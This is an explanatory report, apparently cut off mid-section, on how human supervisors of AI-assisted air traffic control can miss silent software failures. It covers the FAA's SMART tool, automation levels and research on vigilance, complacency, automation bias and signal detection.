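# Human Supervisors and Undetected Failures in AI-Assisted Traffic Control

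## What do traffic supervisors do, and what does AI now do beside them?

Air traffic control is the service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them through the sky in good order. People do this work, with the help of radar, radios and a growing amount of software. Railways, road networks and power grids have control rooms of the same general kind, where a few people watch screens that represent many moving things and step in when something is going wrong. As software takes over more of the predicting and recommending, these people become supervisors in the sense that researchers on automation give the word: their task is to watch a machine and intervene when it fails. (Aviation also has a narrower use. The person in charge of a shift in a control tower is the operations supervisor.)

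AI traffic-control software rarely fails, but some of its failures give no sign. The supervisor may then miss the failure, notice it too late, or notice it without knowing what it is. To understand how this can happen, we first need to know what the supervisor does.

### A conflict between two aircraft

Air traffic services divide the airspace into sectors, and each sector has a controller or small team responsible for every aircraft in it. In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, the usual minimum separation is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the figures trainees learn at NATS, the main British air traffic service. Either distance is enough by itself, so one aircraft may fly directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart.

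Suppose two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at a right angle, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other 84. They are about 116 miles apart, and nothing on the radar screen looks wrong. But if neither turns, climbs or descends, they will pass about 2.8 miles from each other in a little over ten minutes. This is a conflict, a predicted situation in which two aircraft will come closer than the required minimum. Because conflicts are predictions, a good part of a controller's skill lies in looking ahead.

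The controller can, for example, tell one crew to descend 1,000 feet, after which the sideways distance no longer matters, or turn one aircraft to pass behind the other. First she has to check that the new level or heading does not create a conflict with a third aircraft, and that it fits her agreement with the neighbouring sector, since controllers settle in advance the point and level at which they hand over each aircraft. Then she gives the instruction by radio. The pilot repeats it (the readback), and she listens for mistakes and watches the radar to check that the aircraft complies.

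NATS also teaches its trainees that, after each instruction, the traffic should be in a state that would stay safe if the controller gave no more instructions. Carvell and colleagues describe this habit as fail-safe. It matters for automation too, because a person or a program can then lapse for a while without harm.

Researchers call the mental picture behind this work situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose 1995 model most of the field still uses, divided it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as two aircraft and their positions, headings and heights. The second is understanding what it means, in this case that the aircraft are at the same height and their tracks meet. The third is projecting what comes next, which is that they will be 2.8 miles apart in ten minutes. Each level depends on the one before it, so a controller who misreads a height will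 also misjudge what comes next, even if her calculations are correct.

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) lists four weaknesses that controllers share with skilled operators elsewhere. They have trouble spotting unexpected and infrequent events, extrapolating complicated flight paths, and holding information in working memory while they solve a problem, and they tend to see what they expect to see. But according to the Council, controllers solve problems very well when they have accurate information that stays in view, and better than automation when the problem calls for creativity or knowledge from a distant field. This suggests a division of labour in which software extrapolates the paths and the person resolves the conflicts. However, the software's own failures are unexpected and infrequent, so the person has to catch the kind of event that people are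 weak at spotting.

Traffic managers, the other kind of worker who matters here, work further ahead than controllers. They plan flows and schedules across a wide area rather than separating individual aircraft. They decide how many flights an airport can take in the next few hours, which routes to close when a line of storms moves in, and whether to order a ground stop, which holds departing flights on the ground. In the United States, the national centre for this work is the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. A controller's mistake can put two aircraft too close together within minutes, while a traffic manager's mistake more often sends too many aircraft into one sector an hour or two later, making the job harder for the controller there.

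### Stages and degrees of automation

"Automation" ranges from a program that highlights a number to one that flies the aircraft. The National Research Council set out a ten-level scale of automation for choosing actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person afterwards, or only on request, or only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts entirely without the person. The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for a supervisor, because at level 6 the action goes ahead even if the supervisor is distracted and does nothing.

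The Council also saw that a single scale was too crude, because a system may do a great deal to gather and process information but nothing to choose an action. It therefore used separate scales for information, choice and execution. Two years later Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the information scale in two, which produced the four stages that most later research uses: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending or selecting an action, and acting. In the example of the crossing pair, a machine acquires information when it turns radar returns into labels on a screen, analyses it when it computes the 2.8 miles, recommends an action when it proposes that the second aircraft descend, and acts when it sends that instruction to the cockpit over a data link.

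The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does across these stages. A program that colours the two labels red has a low degree, and one that picks the descent and transmits it has a high one. The Council described its levels as qualitative and relative, and there is no unit for measuring how much more automated one system is than another. It still advised that the more uncertain and risky the consequences of a task, the lower the level at which a machine should choose the action. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, but an instruction to a pilot is less predictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get it wrong.

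### Which kinds of software are in use

The oldest kind is the rule-based alert. It extends each aircraft's path forward, compares the predicted distances between aircraft with a fixed threshold, and warns the controller when a pair falls below it. An engineer can read the rule and work out in advance when it will fire. Controllers have had such alerts for decades, and the technology in air traffic control has not moved much beyond them. Carvell and colleagues, who work at NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in January 2026 that no existing system automates controllers' decisions, and that the tools in service point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. This claim comes from the introduction to a research paper, not from a survey of the world's control centres. Still, several of them run or train for one of the larger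 air traffic services, and they would have little reason to overlook a competing system already in use.

Learned decision support is newer. It uses a model fitted to past data, rather than a hand-written rule, to predict congestion or delay and sometimes to recommend a response, while a person still makes the decision. Airlines adopted it before governments did. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) describes how dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan flights from the ground, use a program named Flyways AI that combines traffic, weather and wind data and offers them routes to choose from. The company that makes Flyways has now built the system that American air traffic managers use.

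Some experimental programs, called agents, issue the instructions themselves. NATS and its partners have two, Hawk and Falcon, which control simulated aircraft in a simulated sector and have never handled real ones. Hawk follows a tree of rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for good trajectories by trial and improvement, so neither is a learned model. A supervisor has reason to care both about how much a program does and, separately, about how it was built. Carvell and colleagues judge ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, to be the closest to an operational system for automating decisions. It also relies on hand-made heuristics, and it was not yet in operation when they wrote.

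### SMART

The most prominent learned system in traffic control today is American. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States and runs its air traffic control, chose Air Space Intelligence, the small company behind Flyways AI, to supply two linked products. The FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) that one of them, Flow Management Data and Services, will become the data backbone of the Command Center. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is an enhancement within it that coordinates schedules and flight paths before aircraft depart. The contract is worth $875 million over twelve years.

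SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty, to forecast where congestion will arise and recommend routes and departure times that would avoid it. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave the example of the software predicting an overload 45 days ahead and the FAA moving some flights five or ten minutes earlier or later. According to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, the first planned use was more modest, rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled. By November, most of the results officials cited were reroutes around weather or traffic.

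Ryan (2026) reported at the launch, in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, that SMART's users are traffic managers. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center, which sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to adopt them. Airlines can then accept or decline a new route. In terms of the stages above, SMART acquires and analyses information and recommends actions, but does not carry them out. It seems to belong near level 4 on the Council's ten-level scale.

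The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. In October it added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions, and on 10 November it announced an extension to all 22 US en-route centres. By then, AVweb reported, the FAA credited SMART with rerouting 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day since the launch, which is little evidence of how the system behaves in unusual conditions.

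Facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent, Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). That rate could result from careful review of good recommendations or from a habit of approving them. Telling which would require knowing how reviewers handled bad recommendations, but nobody has reported how many of the 58 were bad or whether the eight refusals were the right ones. The same uncertainty applies to the chain of reviewers. Several reviewers are a strong protection if each examines the recommendation afresh, but they are not much better than one if each assumes the previous reviewer has already examined it.

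Officials have responded to these worries by saying that humans decide. Duffy has said so repeatedly, and in October he called the tool "dumb AI". The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, had already said that "Humans will separate airplanes," as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Nothing in the public record contradicts them, and the assurance has some value, because a bad recommendation from SMART has to get past a controller before it can bring two aircraft together. But the assurance only covers who has authority, not whether that person would notice a wrong recommendation, which depends on attention, time and information.

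On the day the FAA's new AI air traffic control system started, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called for the agency to suspend it (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*). He then spoke with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, and described "a good conversation" that eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later he was still among the leaders of a letter in which more than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff, and that according to several sources, frontline workers had heard of the launch only a few days beforehand or not at all (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also objected to the choice of site, because 67 people had died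 there in January 2025 when an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National.

Democrats on the House transportation committee then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that they feared, among other things, that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. The word doesn't fit SMART well, because it usually describes language models that produce fluent falsehoods, and SMART is predictive, not generative, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. The concern still applies, because a predictive model can also be wrong without any sign of doubt.

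The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. At the launch, WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported the union's statement that it had taken no part in the system's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on members. The union repeated the statement in November. Its lack of involvement departs from the National Research Council's 1998 recommendation that users take an active part in developing such tools. The council also recommended introducing them gradually and monitoring early experience closely. Transportation officials say that phased testing, training and assessments took place before the system was extended beyond the Washington area. The lawmakers' letter had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If the 90 days began at the launch,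 the national extension came around day 50.

### Three ways to miss a failure

Two obvious failures occurred that same autumn. On the day SMART started, a circuit blew at a control facility in Philadelphia, and technicians found that a construction crew had cut the backup line. Then on 13 November, three days after the national extension, the FAA stopped flights nationwide because of a telecommunications outage. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence denied any connection with its product. The company had an interest in denying it, but unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) also blamed something else, a network update that caused a reboot and a crash. The stop lasted about five hours. Outages like these are expensive, but everyone knows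 at once that something has failed, and there is a safe response, which is to keep aircraft on the ground.

A silent failure, by contrast, produces no alarm or other sign that the system has stopped working correctly. In the crossing-pair example, the controller might have a conflict-prediction tool that has worked well for years. Today it is using an old height for one of the aircraft, so it computes 2,000 feet of vertical separation where there is none and raises no alert.

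She may not notice, because no alert normally means no conflict and she has other aircraft to attend to. The pair pass 2.8 miles apart. If no collision follows, quite possibly nobody will learn of the tool's error that day, and the error will remain the next day.

She may notice the conflict late. With eight minutes left, a small turn or an unhurried descent is enough. Forty seconds before the two aircraft breach the separation minimum, they are 12 miles apart and closing at about 11 miles a minute. Even if she understands the situation perfectly by then, that may be too little time for her to choose an instruction, transmit it and hear the readback, and for the crew to get the aircraft to respond.

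She may also notice in time that something is wrong but not understand what. For example, the labels show two aircraft at the same level, but the tool gives no warning. She may have misread a label, or the tool may have lost track of one aircraft or stopped predicting altogether. Working out which of these has happened is diagnosis, as distinct from detection. She can separate this pair without a diagnosis, but she needs one to know whether the tool is still reliable for the other dozen aircraft in her sector.

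A traffic manager can be in the same position even with hours to spare. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that SMART's better weather information opens routes that the older system would have ruled out. A recommended route that looks wrong to an experienced manager may therefore be a mistake or the kind of improvement the FAA paid for. The recommendation draws on some 200 streams of data, so the manager can't quickly tell which it is.

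## Why do people who watch reliable automation notice its failures late?

Lisanne Bainbridge described the traffic manager's difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before software like SMART existed. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied operators of chemical plants and other industrial processes. She noted that engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides because human judgement is not good enough, it is unclear whose answer should stand when the two differ, so she concluded that the monitor's task is impossible.

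Her five-page paper reports no experiment of its own, but experimenters before and after her found several reasons why people who watch a machine miss its failures. It helps to separate these reasons because they lead to trouble in different circumstances, some late in a dull shift, for example, and others in the busiest ten minutes of the day.

### A long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed submarines late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the job. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second, and responded on the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Later experimenters found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in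 many other watching tasks.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Watching for unlikely abnormalities is therefore humanly impossible, she argued, and an audible alarm has to do it. This leaves open who will notice when the alarm stops working. "Impossible" seems too strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught most of the jumps. But his pointer jumped many times in two hours, while a mature conflict-prediction tool may run for months without a serious failure. Detection tends to get worse as signals become rarer, so the laboratory results probably understate how hard such failures are to notice.

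If declining vigilance is the cause, failures should go unnoticed mainly late in a watch, on quiet displays, and when the sign of failure is faint or brief. In *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron (2019) reviewed the research on failure detection and reported that observers do better when signals are stronger, last longer or come more often. They also do better when the experimenter gives them stimulants, plays loud noise or threatens them with an electric shock.

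Researchers partly know what people think about when they are not attending to the automation. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) collected estimates that people spend between 24 and 60 per cent of their time thinking about something other than their current task. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler asked pilots in a simulator, at intervals during an approach, what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters and did not use the time to plan the rest of the flight, contrary to the common argument that automation frees people to think ahead.

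### Steady reliability

People also miss failures when they are busy, as a controller with a dozen aircraft is. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published the first experiment to show this effect of automation, which they called complacency. They gave people who were not pilots a simplified flying task in three parts. The participants tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Sometimes the system failed to deal with one, and the participant had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

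When participants looked after the engines themselves while doing the other two tasks, they detected about 70 per cent of the malfunctions. With the automatic system in charge, they detected fewer than 40 per cent, according to figures Gawron takes from a later summary by Parasuraman and others. Pilots using automation did somewhat better, but still detected fewer than 60 per cent. Performance was worst when the automation's reliability was both high and constant.

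People who had only the engines to watch detected the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. If declining vigilance were the explanation, they should have done worse, because a single dull task ought to be the hardest to stay alert for. Participants with three tasks seem to have shifted their attention to the two they had to do by hand and left the third to the automation, which usually worked. Studies of eye movements fit this account, since people look less often at the raw information when automation is handling it. Two groups of experimenters put the automated task in the middle of the screen, but this did not solve the problem, perhaps because participants looked at the task without attending to it.

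The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, describes evidence that a single failure does not necessarily end such habits. In one experiment, both students and pilots were as quick to turn the automation on after it had failed as before. Parasuraman's participants relied on the engine monitor less after a simulated catastrophic failure, but they still relied on it for a while. Earlier studies had found that trust recovers slowly after a failure. The Council suggests that people keep using automation after a failure because they discount occasional failures when a system is reliable overall.

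### Watching instead of acting

A supervisor can pay attention throughout and still be slow to take over. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published the experiment that most later work on the out-of-the-loop problem cites. People made navigation decisions with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The help ranged from none, to advice they could accept or reject, to the program deciding and acting alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

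People who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss was greatest under full automation, and it affected understanding, the second of Endsley's three levels. Participants who used the automation perceived the facts about as well as those who worked by hand, but understood less well what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to relate the facts to each other and to a goal, but someone watching a program choose can read the same facts without doing so. If this explanation is right, even people who never looked away would be slow to take over, and watching more attentively would not remove the delay.

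Bainbridge had already observed that operators work from a mental picture of the process, made up of their own recent predictions and decisions rather than the raw readings, and that this picture takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over suddenly has no time to prepare this way. Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. The readings stay near their targets while the controller makes larger and larger corrections, and by the time a trend appears on the display, the process may be beyond control.

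Experiments disagree on whether people detect failures better when they control a system themselves or when they watch automation control it. Colleen Kessel and Christopher Wickens had people follow a moving target on a screen, and changed without warning how the system responded to the controls. In experiments over several years, people who were steering detected the change faster and more accurately than people who watched an autopilot steer. Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry found the reverse in 1977, when 15 professional pilots landed a simulated airliner in zero visibility. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the parts of the flying they were doing by hand, and every failure they missed altogether was in one of those parts. Gawron favours the engineer William Rouse's explanation, which is that controlling helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves enough capacity to use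 them, but otherwise only adds work. Landing in zero visibility used up the pilots' capacity, unlike following a target.

In traffic control, then, keeping the person active will not help at every workload. A controller who issues the instructions learns from each readback and each turn an aircraft makes whether her picture of the traffic is right, but in a crowded sector she may have no time to compare it with the tool's. But controllers who only watched recorded traffic in an experiment by Endsley and Mark Rodgers were poor at detecting conflicts, as Gouraud and colleagues note.

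In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task with various divisions of labour between person and computer. People recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions, as the earlier experiment would suggest. But their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because they had more time to look around. So higher measured awareness does not guarantee a quick recovery.

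### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other available evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. In their research, students and pilots made errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, following the aid's recommendation although reliable instruments contradicted it. Employers had introduced such aids explicitly to reduce human error, as the NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* notes.

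Complacency concerns how often people check, whereas automation bias can affect someone who has the contrary evidence in front of her. In the crossing-pair example, the controller may trust the lack of an alert more than the two labels and conclude that she has misjudged the tracks. If she reasons this way, she will make the same mistake at any point in a shift, however many tasks she has.

In an experiment that Gawron also describes, José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. One aid made the student enter readings from the affected systems before it gave its advice. The other did the whole diagnosis by itself. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered readings also approached the problem in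 a more structured way. Entering the readings seems to have kept them thinking about the evidence.

Following an aid can still be reasonable. If the tool is right more often than the controller when they disagree, she will be right more often by always following it than by always following her own judgement. Ideally, she would recognise the cases in which the tool is wrong, but to do that she needs knowledge of her own.

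### Skills that go unused

Bainbridge thought that automation erodes this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. The hardest of these is taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual from operators whose skills have declined over months of watching.

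Bainbridge's example was a simple adjustment to a process. An experienced operator makes few movements and brings the output smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Timing and fine control deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has been watching an automatic plant for long enough may perform like the beginner. The expert then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from her own clumsiness. Bainbridge argued that mental skills also deteriorate without practice. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it frequently, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. They remember little of what they are taught in a classroom if they don't also practice it.

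Skill loss works on a longer timescale than the other mechanisms. It should cause little trouble in the first years after automation arrives, when the supervisors are former manual operators, and more when their successors take over. Bainbridge worried that the automatic systems of her time relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Her argument implies that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training. She based this on general findings about memory and practice, not on measurements of supervisors over many years. It is plausible that supervisors' skills would decline in this way, but her paper gives no way to estimate how fast.

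### Why a rational observer also misses rare failures

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists adopted in the 1950s, explains why people might miss failures even if they never tired, kept all their skills and weighed the evidence correctly.

Suppose that whenever our controller checks her conflict-prediction tool, she gets some ambiguous evidence about whether it is working, such as a label that seems not to agree with the tool's output. She can ignore the mismatch or investigate it. If she ignores it and the tool has failed, that is a miss. If she investigates and the tool is sound, that is a false alarm, which costs her time that the other aircraft needed. Investigating is worthwhile when

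P(failure | evidence) × cost of a miss > P(normal | evidence) × cost of a false alarm

Here P(failure | evidence) means the probability that the tool has failed, given what she has seen. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, lets us rewrite the condition as

P(evidence | failure) ÷ P(evidence | normal) > odds against a failure × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

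The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely she would be to see this evidence if the tool had failed than if it were running normally. The right-hand side is the best threshold, which depends only on how rare failures are and how bad each of the two mistakes is.

As an invented example, suppose the tool fails in one check out of 1,000, so the odds against a failure are 999 to 1, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 999 × 1/100, or almost exactly ten, so she should act only on evidence that is at least about ten times as likely under failure as under normal running. If a mismatch is only five times as likely when the tool has failed, she should let it pass, even though it is evidence of a failure and a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

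How many failures the controller catches also depends on how different a failure looks from normal running. The usual model treats the evidence as a random number with a bell-shaped distribution, whose average is higher when the tool has failed. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of ten, the controller catches 44 per cent of failures. She could catch 84 per cent by investigating whenever the evidence favoured failure at all, but she would then raise false alarms in about 159 of every 1,000 checks of a sound tool, compared with 16 under the stricter threshold. With the losses we assumed for misses and false alarms, the extra false alarms would more than double her total losses.

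The same model shows what happens when one of the numbers changes. All the figures below are invented or follow from invented ones.

| Failures | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Sensitivity | Best threshold | Failures caught | Checks of a sound tool that lead to an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 4% | 0.3% |
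| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 90% |

When the tool becomes ten times as reliable, the controller rightly becomes more sceptical of any sign of failure, and the share of failures she catches falls from 44 to 10 per cent. In 10,000 checks, the less reliable tool would fail ten times and she would miss between five and six of the failures, while the better tool would fail once and she would probably miss it. Fewer failures get past her in total with the better tool, but anyone who counts her as a full second layer of protection overestimates her contribution, and that error grows as the tool improves.

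Halving her sensitivity reduces the share of failures she catches even more, from 44 per cent to 4. Skill loss would have this kind of effect, since a person who no longer knows what normal traffic looks like will find it harder to notice when traffic is abnormal.

We assume that a miss is, on average, as bad as 100 false alarms. A miss could lead to a collision, but most undetected errors in a conflict-prediction tool don't coincide with a pair of aircraft on course to collide. If we raise the figure to 100,000 false alarms, the rational controller catches practically every failure, but she also investigates nine out of ten outputs when the tool is working properly, so she is more or less doing its job by hand.

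The calculation assumes that she knows how often the tool fails, but nobody counts silent failures. It also assumes that she looks. How often she should look is a separate problem, and much of the argument about complacency depends on the answer.

### Does complacency explain anything?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers on human supervision of machines, objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for accident investigators). Their argument rests on optimal sampling. A person with many displays can look at only one at a time, so how often she checks each should depend on how quickly it changes and how much is at stake. She should rarely check a display that is almost never wrong. Even with the best possible schedule, a failure will sometimes begin and do its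 harm between two looks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator would have to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that she looked less often.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They objected that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts, that no observation could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was not designed to cover.

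The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in the Florida Everglades in 1972 shows the force of the first charge. According to the National Research Council, the crew were busy with a possible landing-gear problem and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. They did not monitor their altitude, although the instruments showed the descent and a controller who had seen it asked them an ambiguous question. If our only evidence that they were complacent about the autopilot is that they did not check the altitude, calling them complacent does not explain why they failed to check it. The landing-gear problem may have held their attention so completely that they would have missed the descent whatever they thought of autopilots.

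Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker, Hollnagel and a third critic, David Woods, in 2008. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. If awareness can be low while performance is still good, then low awareness is not the same thing as bad performance, and a theory that uses it to predict who will recover slowly can be tested and proved wrong. This seems a sound answer for situation awareness, and Endsley and Kiris's experiment is an example of it. The answer is less useful for defending complacency, which was not one of the three concepts they set out to defend.

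The best defence of complacency as an explanation comes from studies that track where people look. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, acknowledge that it is circular to infer complacency from an error and then use it to explain the error. They define complacency by how much attention people give to monitoring, which an experimenter can record before anything goes wrong. In several experiments, participants who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated part of the display. Measuring attention avoids this circularity, but it does not resolve Moray and Inagaki's objection that looking less at a reliable system may be the right policy. Merritt and colleagues accept that moving attention to manual tasks may be rational.

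Researchers have also tried to find out whether some people are more prone to complacency than others. In a survey of 475 online workers, attitudes towards monitoring predicted how often respondents said they would check an automated system in imaginary situations, with a correlation of 0.42. This is respectable for a questionnaire, but both measures were self-reported, so the result gives an air traffic service little reason to think it could solve the problem by hiring different people.

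Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since broadened the critics' case. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, they complain that their field treats human variability as a defect, although systems work only because people adapt to what the designers did not foresee. They cite anaesthetists who had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation to make it usable, and the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down. It would be unreasonable to call those pilots complacent. But people can adapt to a fault only after they notice that something is wrong, so this argument offers little help with a tool that fails without a sign.

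The dispute matters in practice because investigators who find complacency tend to recommend more vigilance. But if a controller was already dividing her attention about as well as anyone could, checking the conflict-prediction tool more often would mean looking less often at something else, possibly the aircraft.

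## How much worse is failure detection in traffic control experiments?

Traffic control experiments give no single figure for how much worse failure detection is. People who supervised usually noticed problems later, by 12 seconds to almost two minutes. They also missed more problems in some experiments but not in others, perhaps because only some participants had seen the automation fail before. The experiments also made different comparisons. One compared supervising with controlling traffic by hand, while others compared two kinds of automation.

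### Controllers who only watched

Under a proposal called Free Flight, pilots would have taken over responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart, and controllers would have become monitors. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published a test of this idea in 2001. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of research notes on their paper, 14 certified controllers each did two tasks in a simulator. In one, they controlled the traffic, finding conflicts and giving instructions to resolve them. In the other, they only watched the traffic and clicked a button to report each conflict they saw. They did each task with an average of 11 aircraft and with an average of 17. Metzger and Parasuraman used the same traffic for both tasks so that neither had easier conflicts, but they rotated the map and changed the call signs.

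On average, the controllers reported a conflict 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were watching. Nearly all of this difference came from the busy sessions with 17 aircraft, where watching delayed detection by 118 seconds. With 11 aircraft, watching caused no delay. The crossing pair in our earlier example closes at about 11 miles a minute, so the two aircraft would get 22 miles closer during a delay of 118 seconds.

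Watching did not make the controllers miss significantly more conflicts, but denser traffic did. They missed 15 per cent of the conflicts with 11 aircraft and 65 per cent with 17. An increase that large is less surprising given that a controller has to compare pairs of aircraft, and the number of pairs rises from 55 to 136. The missed conflicts also make the measured delay in dense traffic less reliable. A conflict that nobody reports has no detection time, so that delay is presumably based on only the third or so of conflicts that the controllers noticed.

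The controllers also remembered 17 per cent of aircraft altitudes after controlling and 6 per cent after watching, although the difference was marginally significant. They did not find watching any less work than controlling. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that controlling made monitoring easier but added the job of resolving conflicts, and that the two effects cancelled out.

The controllers in this experiment were watching pilots, so no software failed. Metzger and Parasuraman regarded this as equivalent to watching software, since in both cases the controller does not make the decisions. They did not test that equivalence, and a controller may well trust a crew differently from a program.

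In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) next gave experienced controllers a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft, again in simulated Free Flight. When the program was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the program was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it than with it. A single conflict is a limited basis for an estimate. But neither the conflict's difficulty nor inexperience can explain the result, because the same conflict appeared in both conditions and the controllers were fully qualified.

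### Highlighting a conflict or resolving it

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run the largest recent experiments, using a simplified air traffic control task on desktop computers. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) recruited 204 students and gave each half a different kind of automation. "Return to manual" means a person takes over a task that the automation has failed to complete.

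Participants managed a sector with about eight aircraft at a time. They had to accept aircraft as they entered, hand them over as they left, and keep any two at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart. The lower-degree automation coloured every pair of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths. The participant had to work out which pairs would conflict and which would pass safely, then resolve the conflicts. The higher-degree automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and recorded the change in a log.

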